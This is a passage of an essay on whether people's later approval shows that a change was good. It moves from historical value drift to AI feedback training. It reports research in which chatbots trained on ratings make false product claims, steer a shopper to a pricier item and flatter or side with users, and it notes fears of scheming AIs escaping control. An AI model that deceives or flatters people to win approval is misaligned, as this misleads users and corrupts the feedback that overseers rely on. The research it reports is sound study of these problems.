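One condition for treating later approval as evidence that a change was good is that the people approving know what it did. Drivers who were happy with leaded petrol did not know that it was lowering their children's IQs, so their satisfaction was very weak evidence of its safety. When people know about only some of a change's effects, their approval counts only for those effects.

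They also need an alternative that they understand and could realistically choose. Being free to leave on their own isn't enough if the benefits depend on everyone leaving together, as the college students on TikTok and Instagram found.

The hardest condition is that the change itself should not have produced the judgement. People can meet this condition if they learn from experience, because the change has then supplied evidence. They fail it if the change has supplied the standard by which they judge it, or the attachments that make regret impossible. Howard's comparison is useful because it includes what people would think if the change had not happened. If they would be equally content without it, the contentment of those who have it is little evidence that the change was good.

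Stockholm's congestion charge doesn't clearly pass that test. People in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, were much less favourable to the idea and did not seem to regret not having one, but they had never tried it. Ideally, we would ask people who have lived with a change, then without it, and can still choose.

Stockholmers were in that position when they voted in September 2006, after their trial ended. Party loyalties and the mayor's broken promise affected some votes, and a trial of about half a year is too short to reveal every effect. Even so, that narrow yes vote is better evidence that the charge was a good idea than the much higher support in 2011, when no major party wanted to abolish it.

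## Is the gap between us and our ancestors progress or only change?

Stockholm's voters could judge their city with and without a congestion charge by much the same standards. Over centuries, people's standards change too. We judge the past by present values, so the present would look better to us even if values had changed at random.

Suppose there are many separate moral questions, each with two possible answers, and that on every question each generation has a 10% chance of switching sides for no good reason. We would agree with our parents' generation on 90% of the questions and with our grandparents' on 82%. The figure for people *k* generations back is (1 + 0.8^*k*) / 2, which falls to 55% after ten generations, little better than chance. To us, history would look like steady progress towards the right answers. People in 1700 would have seen the same pattern, but leading to their own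 views. The formula also holds for people *k* generations ahead, so if we could see our descendants, they would seem to be in steady decline.

We can't use our approval of past value changes to tell progress from *drift*, which is value change that earlier people would have had no reason to accept. A better test is whether they would have accepted a change by their own standards if they had known the facts and listened to everyone it affected. Nobody can run this test, but what people argued at the time gives some idea of the result.

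### Changes that informed ancestors might have accepted

In most of the clearest examples of progress, a society stops treating some group of people badly. Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master. This was largely a claim of fact, and it was false. If someone would gain from being free and nobody else would lose, almost anyone in history would have agreed that freedom was better for that person. Defenders of slavery therefore usually had to argue that slaves benefited from it or that society could not do without them. Aristotle already understood the terms a critic would have needed to persuade him, since he reported that some of his contemporaries thought slavery unnatural and remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

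In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a traditional argument that the gap is progress. If someone could sit down with Aristotle and explain why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree. In that case, if he had somehow prevented later people from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. Carlsmith does not claim to have proved this.

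People who had been excluded from the argument also supplied facts that others lacked. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, published his life story in London in 1789, and it went through nine editions in about five years. The book gave readers who had assumed that slaves did not much mind their condition good reason to reconsider.

Some defenders of slavery would probably have kept their views even if they had known the facts. In December 1860 Mississippi sent William Harris to persuade Georgia to leave the Union. He told the Georgians that his state would rather see the last of its white people burn on a single pyre than live as the equals of Black people. Harris believed many false things about race, but he also seems to have valued rank for its own sake, and correcting his beliefs might not have changed that. Slave owners also stood to lose money from abolition, and in 1833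 Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate British owners. Asking whether someone would free a slave if nobody lost anything by it therefore does not describe the choice people faced.

Societies have also converged, which is some evidence of progress. If values changed at random, separate societies should have moved in different directions, but every country has now abolished slavery in law, the last being Mauritania in 1981. People everywhere may have been responding to the same reasons. Pressure and imitation could also explain the convergence, since Britain used its naval power to press many other governments into giving up the slave trade, and countries copy one another for reasons that have little to do with argument.

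### Values that people dropped without refuting

People in many past societies would be dismayed at how little we see of our second cousins and how much we gossip about celebrities we have never met. An eighteenth-century gentleman might have conceded that courts settle quarrels more fairly than duels and still have thought it servile to let a judge defend his honour, and nobody has shown that this view is wrong. People also shift over time between pride and humility, or between honesty and tact, and there is no obvious reason to think each shift brings them nearer to the right balance.

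Many of these values once had practical uses. Before pensions and police, people depended on relatives, and a man known for avenging insults was safer from attack. Strong loyalty to relatives also encourages nepotism, so a large society may run better when that loyalty is weaker. But people came to love their families and their honour for their own sake, so telling them that the state now does what their cousins used to do would miss what they cared about.

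Gwern's *The Narrowing Circle* argues that the usual story of progress is selective. In that story, people expand their circle of moral concern from their own tribe to all of humanity and then to animals. Gwern points out that modern people have also expelled many beings from the circle, above all the gods and spirits that used to fill much of it. We celebrate the additions and leave out the removals by saying that those beings don't exist, so the story assumes what it is supposed to prove.

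*Beyond the Expanding Circle* replies that people can extend concern too far, to things that have no welfare or interests. This is convincing about gods, because the disagreement is about a fact. If a river god does not exist, neglecting it harms nobody, and a worshipper who learned this would presumably agree. The reply is less convincing about ancestors. They did exist, and whether we can wrong the dead is a question of values that no discovery has settled.

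The economist Robin Hanson has argued in several public debates that the gap between us and our ancestors is drift. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases his debate with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of the modern world and, on reflection, endorse most of its values. Hanson listed changes he thought ancient people would still dislike: we no longer worship their gods or respect family lineages, we talk back to our elders, we put romance above duty to family, and we are more promiscuous and self-indulgent. Mowshowitz answered that much ancient worship was a bargain, so a Greek who learned that Apollo gave nothing in return would stop without regret. Hanson replied that most people never saw their attitudes to marriage, war and death as bargains.

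This question is hard to settle partly because the amount of change depends on how abstractly we describe a value. In a debate with the AI researcher Katja Grace, also in Lantz, Hanson asked what someone who loves a particular song would want future people to keep. It might be the song, hip hop, music in general, or any difficult activity that allows for skill and expression. He could find no principle for choosing. Grace said that people have reason to preserve whatever they actually value. This seems right, but people often don't know how general their values are. Two thoughtful ancient Greeks could look at the same modern family and disagree about whether it had kept their values or abandoned them.

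The record probably contains both progress and drift. If both continue, our descendants will treat some people, or perhaps animals, better than we do, for reasons we would accept if we understood them. They will also lose interest in some of the things we love most, without finding anything wrong with them.

### Hanson on strange descendants

Hanson thinks values change mostly through competition between cultures and only a little through argument. A practice spreads when the groups that follow it grow or when others copy them. When people took up farming, for example, they came to value obedience and hierarchy. As they have grown richer over the past few centuries, they have partly returned to foragers' values, with more travel, art and sexual freedom. If Hanson is right, descendants with alien values eventually replace every generation, and this would continue even without AI.

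AI would speed up cultural change. In the debates, Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years, down from about a thousand years a few centuries ago, and he thinks culture changes roughly in step with the economy. Someone who lives to 75 now sees about five doublings. If AI made the economy double every year, the same amount of change would take five years. People would have to live among their strange descendants instead of dying before they arrived. Hanson thinks whoever dominated the economy could adapt to that pace, but they might not be human.

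He is fairly relaxed about this because he expects companies to build AI systems to resemble us, so that they can fill roles designed for humans. He argues that our ancestors took the same risk in allowing us to exist, and that we should let our descendants choose what to become, as we did. He worries more that a civilisation that coordinated to prevent unwelcome change might never leave the solar system and would slowly decay.

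*Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes how Hanson's writing later took a darker tone. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that norms within each culture now change faster than they did centuries ago, while there are fewer distinct cultures and weaker competition to remove harmful changes. He thinks falling birth rates are one result. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes market competition will keep the cultures of AI systems fit to survive, and opposes laws that would tie those systems to human culture.

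Hanson's views are more consistent than they look. He was never much troubled by descendants who differ from us, and he now worries that they might fail to thrive. But a culture can spread without being good for anyone in it, and the AI culture that competes best might not need humans. People who care about what the future contains, and not only about whether it grows, need another reason to welcome it.

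### Would the Greeks be glad?

Aren't we glad, Hanson asks, that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like themselves? Carlsmith answers that almost anyone would be glad, whatever their values, just as people who owe their lives to a bad policy may be glad of that policy. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't steered the future. We should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not control us.

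Either answer is a problem for Hanson's argument. If informed Greeks would accept our values, they lost little by not controlling the future, and their example gives us no reason to put up with values we would never accept. If our values would horrify them even when fully informed, following their example means accepting a future that would horrify us. Carlsmith asks why anyone should want that. Hanson's best answer is probably that control would be worse, because a society strong enough to stop drift could also stop growth and the correction of its own mistakes. That may be true, but it is an argument about the dangers of control, and our gladness at how things turned out does not support it.

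Carlsmith thinks Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be. He also doubts that training AI systems for human jobs would give them values like ours, or that laws would still protect people once AI systems had most of the hard power. Hanson can reply that anthropologists have found human values to be extremely varied. Still, every human culture has consisted of people with much the same bodies and brains, so we can't learn from the past how far values would change without those limits.

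Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) discusses the danger of wanting too much control. Yudkowsky has argued that if a very powerful agent pursued values even slightly different from ours, the future could be almost worthless. But other people's values also differ slightly from our own, and our own may change a little next year, after we read a book or fall in love. If such small differences were enough to ruin the future, each of us could safely trust it only to ourselves as we are now. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion and thinks Yudkowsky wouldn't either. He presents it as where the reasoning leads unless something stops it, such as evidence that most people would agree after enough reflection.

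### Has any generation chosen its future?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that humanity has ever controlled its future. Ten thousand years ago, nobody decided that farming would displace foraging, or that states, slavery, epidemics and stricter divisions between men and women would follow. He argues that as long as societies compete strongly or values drift at random, no generation really gets to choose what comes later. This makes it unclear what people mean when they worry that AI will make us lose control.

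Garfinkel separates the question of whether the outcome will be worse from the question of whether we will have less freedom to choose it. Farming may have led to a world that foragers would have hated, but it did not take away any power they had over the distant future. AI could also lead to a world we would hate without reducing our power over the distant future, and Garfinkel thinks the result could be much worse by our values than farming was by theirs. People can also lose control over their own lives without losing any over the long run. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep humans in a simulated world. Those humans may have about as much influence on the distant future as foragers had, but they have far less say in how they live.

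Garfinkel thinks technology and economic change have done more than value drift to transform societies. He guesses that without them, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC as it did. People's values largely changed after they took up farming. They did not start farming because they had become fonder of hierarchy. There are exceptions. Vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for many centuries, and the difference in technology was never large enough to explain it. Garfinkel grants that such differences can be important and last a long time.

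If he is even roughly right, keeping old values would not have been enough to preserve the world that went with them. A band of foragers could have taught its children its beliefs and still lost its land to farmers. People who want the future to reflect their values may need agreements that limit competition more than they need heirs who share those values. Garfinkel allows that AI might give humanity a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. Missing that chance would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen something better than what happens by default.

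### Fixing values in place

Some generations have tried to bind later ones. In early 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any future amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Many who voted for it disliked slavery but hoped to prevent a war. A few states ratified it before the fighting made it pointless.

C. S. Lewis warned against attempts to shape later generations in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith examines in *On the abolition of man* (2024). Lewis imagined an age that learned to make its descendants "what it pleases" through eugenics and scientific education. Those descendants might have wonderful machines, but an earlier generation would already have settled how they would use them. They would be weaker than their ancestors, and a few hundred planners would in effect rule billions. Lewis compared a parent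 who passes on a moral law that binds both parent and child to a grown bird teaching its young to fly. He compared someone who merely picks values for others to a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis sees tyranny in too many places. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You divert it towards a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. You have not brainwashed Alice, because she never existed. Bob isn't your slave either, because he acts on his own values. You caused him to have them, but everyone's values have causes. Leaving the matter to nature would not clearly be better, since nature also produced smallpox and dementia.

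This example fits human societies badly. Children are born without finished values and adults teach them, so a state that wanted to keep a value fixed for centuries would have to censor and punish people who already existed. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He describes young children as partly clay, and says that current methods of training AI repeatedly alter a system that already exists, which may be closer to changing Alice than to creating Bob. He says that a dictator could still tyrannise the future by filling it with happy, loyal copies of himself. He wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irreversible choice.

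Whether or not later generations are glad that values changed, there is another reason against making values permanent. A generation with the power to do so would have kept its mistakes too, because the facts and testimony that exposed them often came later. The Americans of 1861 could not have preserved only the values that would survive reflection, since they did not agree on which those were. But without this power, earlier generations also lost some things that, by their own standards, they would have been right to keep.

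### What the dead can ask of us

Earlier people could not fix the values of later generations, but they left wishes behind. In *What we owe the past*, Austin Chen (2022) argues that we have some obligation to respect those wishes. Chen imagines a devoted conservationist who leaves money to save rainforests, which the grandchildren spend in 2100 on covering the Earth with puppies, pandas and a few other cute animals. Most readers will feel that the grandchildren have wronged someone. Chen also applies the idea to his own life. At 17 he committed to attending Catholic mass every week, and at 27 he still nearly always went, though his view of the Church had become more complicated.

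Chen argues that earlier people were about as intelligent as we are and may have been right where we are wrong. Chen also argues that their wishes may matter in themselves, and that if we honour those wishes, later people may be more willing to honour ours, just as someone who keeps the promises of their younger self has more reason to trust their older self.

Almost everyone would agree that past people may have been right, which makes their views evidence but doesn't give them authority. Someone who examines why earlier generations condemned homosexuality, and finds the reasons bad, doesn't have to give their condemnation any further weight.

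Whether wishes matter after death depends on what makes a life go well. If only experiences count, nothing we do now can help or harm the dead. But some philosophers think a life goes better if the person's desires come true, even if the person never finds out. On their view, the conservationist loses something in 2100. Chen's critics reply that this view would also give weight to our ancestors' wishes about whom people of other races may marry.

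The hope that later people will copy our example is a weak reason to honor past wishes, since we can't tell whether they will, and we could influence them more directly with good arguments. The same reason would also justify honoring bad wishes. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune to found a school for poor white orphan boys. The school kept Black children out until a federal court ordered it to admit them in 1968. Few people today think the order wronged Girard.

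We have more reason to honor the wishes of the dead when someone has made a promise, or when living people benefit from being able to plan for what happens after they die. This justifies enforcing most wills, but not forever. A traditional rule of English law let owners tie up family property for only about the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years. Chen doesn't ask for unlimited obedience either, and mostly recommends small gestures such as visiting graves and upholding wills. Such duties are real, but too modest to determine how a society should live.

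### Does our gladness tell us to leave the future alone?

We can be glad that our ancestors could not fix their values and still have good reason to steer the future ourselves. In the example where values switch at random, every generation is glad that the one before failed to stop the switching, but still has good reason, by its own values, to try to stop it.

Where change was progress, our ancestors had reason not to block it. This supports leaving later people able to learn and to correct us, which can require us to do a lot to shape the future. Schools, free speech and the prevention of a permanent dictatorship all shape it while leaving people free to change their minds. Where change was drift, our ancestors lost something they valued and gained nothing they would have thought made up for it. They would have had reason to resist that change if they could have done so without also preserving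 their mistakes.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the argument against fixed values much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Bentham's Bulldog argues that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so the realistic choice is whether they change through careful reflection or by accident. The blogger would eventually hand most important decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral arguments. People would first need to test the systems on less important decisions and have strong evidence that they were not scheming against humans. Humans might keep control of resources near Earth while AI systems directed the rest of space towards whatever turned out to be most valuable.

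This plan depends on reflection leading to good conclusions. If there are moral facts, a wise enough AI system might discover them. If there are none, the result may depend heavily on the system's starting point and on which arguments its developers trained it to find persuasive. Carlsmith notes that reflection constrained only by coherence can go in many directions, for humans as well as for AI.

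Many people would not accept reflection as a way to decide whether a change in values is progress. A Puritan told in 1650 that informed reflection would end in unbelief might have concluded that reflection was a temptation to resist. The test of what informed ancestors would accept therefore favours people who already trust argument. Handing decisions to AI systems would raise the same difficulty with much more at stake. If the systems' reasoning led to values that people still rejected after hearing every argument, people could not tell whether the systems had discovered something or merely drifted, and they might no longer have the power to stop them.

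## How far can people's approval of AI outputs be trusted?

Learning from human feedback usually relies on ratings that people give before they know how an AI system's advice turned out. Their approval can change once they see the results. In December 1973, most Americans favoured year-round daylight saving time, but many disliked it by February. With AI systems, researchers can check for such a change in minutes by asking people to rate the advice, showing them the outcome and asking them to rate it again.

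### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a chatbot that advises shoppers. A customer's satisfaction at the end of a conversation depends partly on how they expect the purchase to turn out. Someone who has just decided to buy a television may rate the chatbot highly because they expect to like the television, an expectation based largely on what the chatbot told them.

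Liang and colleagues call the benefit that the customer expects the *foresight value*. The *hindsight value* is the benefit predicted by a separate model of the world, which doesn't rely on what the chatbot said. In slightly simplified notation:

- foresight value = Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) × *U*(*s*, *z*)
- hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*, *z*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as the television having an 8K screen, and *z* is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is how well things go for a customer who acts on that state of mind in that world. *b*(*s* | *z*) is the customer's probability for each state, *P*(*s*) is the separate model's probability for it, and each sum covers all possible states.

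The conversation affects *z*, which appears in both formulas because customers' beliefs influence what they buy. In the first formula only, *z* also affects how likely a good outcome seems, so a chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more hopeful.

In the shopping task, a customer scores 1 for buying the cheapest product that meets their requirement, somewhat less for a more expensive one that meets it, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen and none of the televisions has one. If the chatbot says that one does, and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the false answer has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so training on foresight favours the false answer. Training on hindsight favours the honest answer, because the false one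 has a hindsight value of −1.

A chatbot can be trained this way without anyone buying a television. After each conversation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its outcome, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing both.

The simulation can be inaccurate and still help. If it wrongly gives the television a 30% chance of having an 8K screen, the false answer scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still worse than the honest answer. Once the customer has decided to buy, making them more confident doesn't raise the score, because the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. Simulating outcomes therefore removes the incentive to raise false hopes, but it doesn't correct the simulator's own errors. If the simulator gave the television a 60% chance of having an 8K screen, the false answer would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training would favour it.

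### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained some chatbots on immediate ratings and others on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings. The researchers compared this model's choices between two shops with people's choices, and it matched the majority in all ten scenarios they tried.

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. For one chatbot, the average rating reached 0.97 and the average value −0.71, both on scales from −1 to 1. When the same chatbot was trained with simulated outcomes, its rating was lower, at 0.41, but the value was positive, at 0.18. The value was still positive, at 0.12, when a model about a tenth of the size simulated the outcomes.

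The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants saw three products whose features were hidden and received a requirement, such as an 8K screen. They could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

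| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have found no real difference between the two chatbots and might have released the one that gave worse advice.

The task was unusually easy to judge in hindsight. It took about five minutes, no one paid for a television or took it home, and a single fact determined whether the purchase was a mistake. The participants didn't choose their own requirement. They changed their ratings because they had learned something, and they had no time to change what they cared about. The experiment is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward false claims, but it can't show how people would judge advice about a marriage or a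 career after living with the results for years.

One of the chatbots trained on hindsight also found a way to satisfy customers without serving them well. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted, but wouldn't have learned that the cheaper model had adjustable racks too. People can be content with a result because they don't know what else they could have had, and hindsight about their own choice doesn't correct this.

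Ratings improve only gradually as evaluators see more of the future. Liang and colleagues prove that these ratings approach the ideal, assuming later benefits count for steadily less. If each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, the first ten years carry about 65% of the total weight, so a rating given after ten years could still miss about a third of what matters. Leaded petrol was in use for far longer than ten years before most people knew what harm it had done.

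### What people approved of in conversations with Claude

Shopping experiments can't show how often real users approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such answers in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The conversations took place in one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models did most of the reading and classified each conversation by its potential to do three things:

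- distort what the user believed, for example by confirming a delusion;
- replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, for example by declaring a partner "toxic";
- lead the user to act in ways that didn't reflect their own values, for example by scripting every message in a romance.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common was a severe risk of false belief, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

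Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average.

That doesn't prove that people like being misled. People who asked for a finished message got one, and many of these messages may have done no harm. Few users rate their conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. But if the risks had been obvious and unwelcome to users, these conversations should have received less approval than average.

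Developers rarely train directly on thumbs-up ratings, so the researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. They wrote 360 prompts that invited worrying replies, generated 32 replies to each and selected the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies barely changed how common the worrying ones were. This reward model was safer than raw approval would have been, but it did little to discourage such replies.

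### Who regretted it

In some conversations, people described what they had done as a result of Claude's advice. Some regretted sending a Claude-written message to a partner, a relative or someone they were dating, and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others had come to believe in elaborate plots, and had ended relationships or confronted the supposed plotters. Most of them still believed in the plot and expressed no regret.

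In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had done something they regretted or that was out of character. In 0.048%, they found signs that users had come to believe something false. The real figures are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude.

The difference in regret also comes partly from the method. Regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify actions that went against someone's values. People who sent Claude's words and were happy with the result would mostly not have counted, so the study doesn't measure what share of people regret such messages. The lack of regret among people with false beliefs is more informative, because the researchers could identify those beliefs without relying on regret.

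Conversations with signs of a distorted action were rated much less favorably than average, while those in which someone had adopted a false belief were rated more favorably than average.

If this pattern is general, later endorsement is a reasonable test of some kinds of advice and a very poor test of others. Someone who sends a scripted message to a former partner soon gets an answer, or is blocked, and can compare the message with what they would have written. They can still notice that the advice was bad. Someone who believes that colleagues are spying on them will interpret the next technical fault as more spying. If asked a year later whether Claude had helped, that person would probably say yes and be grateful.

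Waiting longer does not solve this, because people would still be judging with the same belief that needs checking. The shoppers in the experiment changed their ratings only because researchers told them the truth about the product. Later endorsement by people with false beliefs means little unless someone establishes the facts independently and those people are willing to listen.

### Flattery

Many users ask AI for advice about ordinary quarrels. AI researchers use the word *sycophancy* for a system's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than is warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided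 with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

Reddit readers can be wrong about a quarrel they know from one side, so the more important evidence comes from experiments with 2,405 people. In one of these, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering one were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that these people rated its answers 9% higher, and that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

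In another of the experiments, people read identical replies labelled as written by a person or by an AI system, and flattery affected them about equally either way. All these measurements came straight after the conversation. Nobody checked whether the participants later apologised, or whether those who didn't came to regret it.

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

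People who used the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt increasingly well understood by it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They spent just as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

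The difference is small, and it was not one of the study's main outcomes. Three of the main outcomes, including how well participants felt other people understood them, showed no clear effect. The researchers had also chosen topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery should do the most damage. Even so, participants did not think less of the flattering chatbot after three weeks. They had no reason to connect a slightly disappointing evening with friends to a pleasant conversation with a chatbot two days earlier, and a developer could not learn from their ratings about an effect they hadn't noticed.

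Offering people a choice may not be enough either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with almost anything. In automated tests, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. By the end, the version told to put accuracy first still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions,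 those who got the accurate one were the least satisfied. They rated their satisfaction 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and they also trusted it less.

These people were discussing matters such as a four-day working week, which have no agreed answer, and they never saw the test results, so they were not choosing falsehood over truth. The accurate version may also have sounded colder, since the instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree. If tone caused the lower approval, a developer could regain approval without losing accuracy by making the model more tactful.

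### Following users for a year

Hardly any studies have followed users long enough to resemble the historical cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on chatbots and mental health as limited, with small samples and a lack of long-term studies. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a lasting benefit to well-being.

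In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. People who used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who kept using it heavily had lower well-being. Most of this link was associated with spending less time with other people in person.

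The link was weak. By this route, a large difference in early use (one standard deviation) went with a drop of only two or three hundredths of a standard deviation in later well-being. The second survey measured use and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more. Nearly two thirds of the original users didn't answer the second survey, and they may have been the ones who had lost interest or were doing worst.

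Three quarters of those who did answer were still using the service, which a company could mistake for endorsement. Students who wished that Instagram did not exist also kept using it, and people can return to a chatbot out of habit or loneliness. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that long-term studies should separate changes in how people use a system from what happens to those people, and specify which changes would count as harmful and why. Otherwise, researchers could report daily use as either satisfaction or dependence.

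### What ratings get right

People's ratings can still be useful. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers who used the chatbot trained on hindsight gave ratings that matched how good their decisions were, even before they learned the outcome. The researchers found no such connection among shoppers who used the other chatbot, which had been trained to please users.

Training a chatbot on people's ratings can teach it to give answers that sound better than they are, even if the ratings are nearly always right. Suppose it could answer a question in 100 ways, and people rate 95 of them accurately, but the other five sound much better than they are. A person who rated a random answer would seldom be fooled. But training favors whichever answer gets the highest rating, so the chatbot is likely to end up giving one of the five. Ratings are therefore more trustworthy for checking a system than for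 training it, as long as nobody has already trained the system to score well on the same kind of rating.

Many tasks also reveal mistakes quickly. About 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined concerned software development, where a user can often run the code before judging it. Users soon find out if a translation confuses its reader or a recipe produces a flat cake. When they can see the outcome before rating the output, their approval is already close to later endorsement. Some mistakes stay hidden for longer, such as a security flaw that nobody notices until someone attacks the program.

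People also notice flattery when there is enough of it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged replies to personal and work conflicts, with tones ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings improved as replies moved from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell once the flattery became excessive, because the AI seemed biased and too eager to please. Naveed and Fain likewise found that their two flattering versions won no more approval than the ordinary one. People who used the accurate version to improve an email did not produce better emails than the others, so the researchers measured no harm from the extra flattery on that task.

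These results are compatible with those of Cheng and Ibrahim. Raters give lower scores to praise they recognise as flattery, but not to agreement that seems like a fair assessment of their situation. Their ratings may therefore discourage obvious flattery while still rewarding a chatbot for taking their side.

There is also a good reason to keep asking users what they want. Someone has to decide, and a developer who overrules users' approval for their own good may know less about their lives than they do. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult letter may be bad at writing letters but still be quite sure what they want to say. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can reasonably defer to others, as patients do to doctors, and that the favourable ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer.

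### What developers say they want

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off. Within days people were posting examples of its absurd praise, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It said afterwards that training on the ratings had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Users' approval had not revealed the problem before release, but public reaction led to a quick correction because the flattery was so easy to see.

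The leading developers now say they aim for more than approval. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Under the October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values.

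Instructions have an advantage over ratings, because people give them before the system's output can please or mislead them. But in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, people usually asked for the moral verdict or the finished script themselves, and those with false beliefs often asked Claude to confirm those beliefs. A model might have to disappoint these people by not following their instructions in order to serve what they valued.

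Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to the idea of later endorsement. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to keep them talking for its own sake, and warns that technology can serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. The constitution accepts some reliance on Claude if the person would "endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it.

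This is a better standard than a thumbs up, but it works only if we ask what people would endorse when they reflect with accurate information. A person who wrongly believes that the neighbours are plotting against them might reflect for a long time and still endorse Claude's help in exposing the plot. Claude has to estimate what the user would endorse if they had the facts, during a conversation in which the user may be its only source of information.

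A published standard also doesn't show how models behave. Naveed and Fain found that their OpenAI model, when not instructed to flatter, took the user's side on 72% to 80% of questions, where an even-handed model would have averaged 50%. That model came out before the latest Model Spec, and the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied came before Anthropic's constitution, so newer models may do better. But the commercial incentive has not changed. If people prefer to return to a chatbot that agrees with them, a company that makes its chatbot more frank may lose customers to one that doesn't.

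### Approval and handing over decisions

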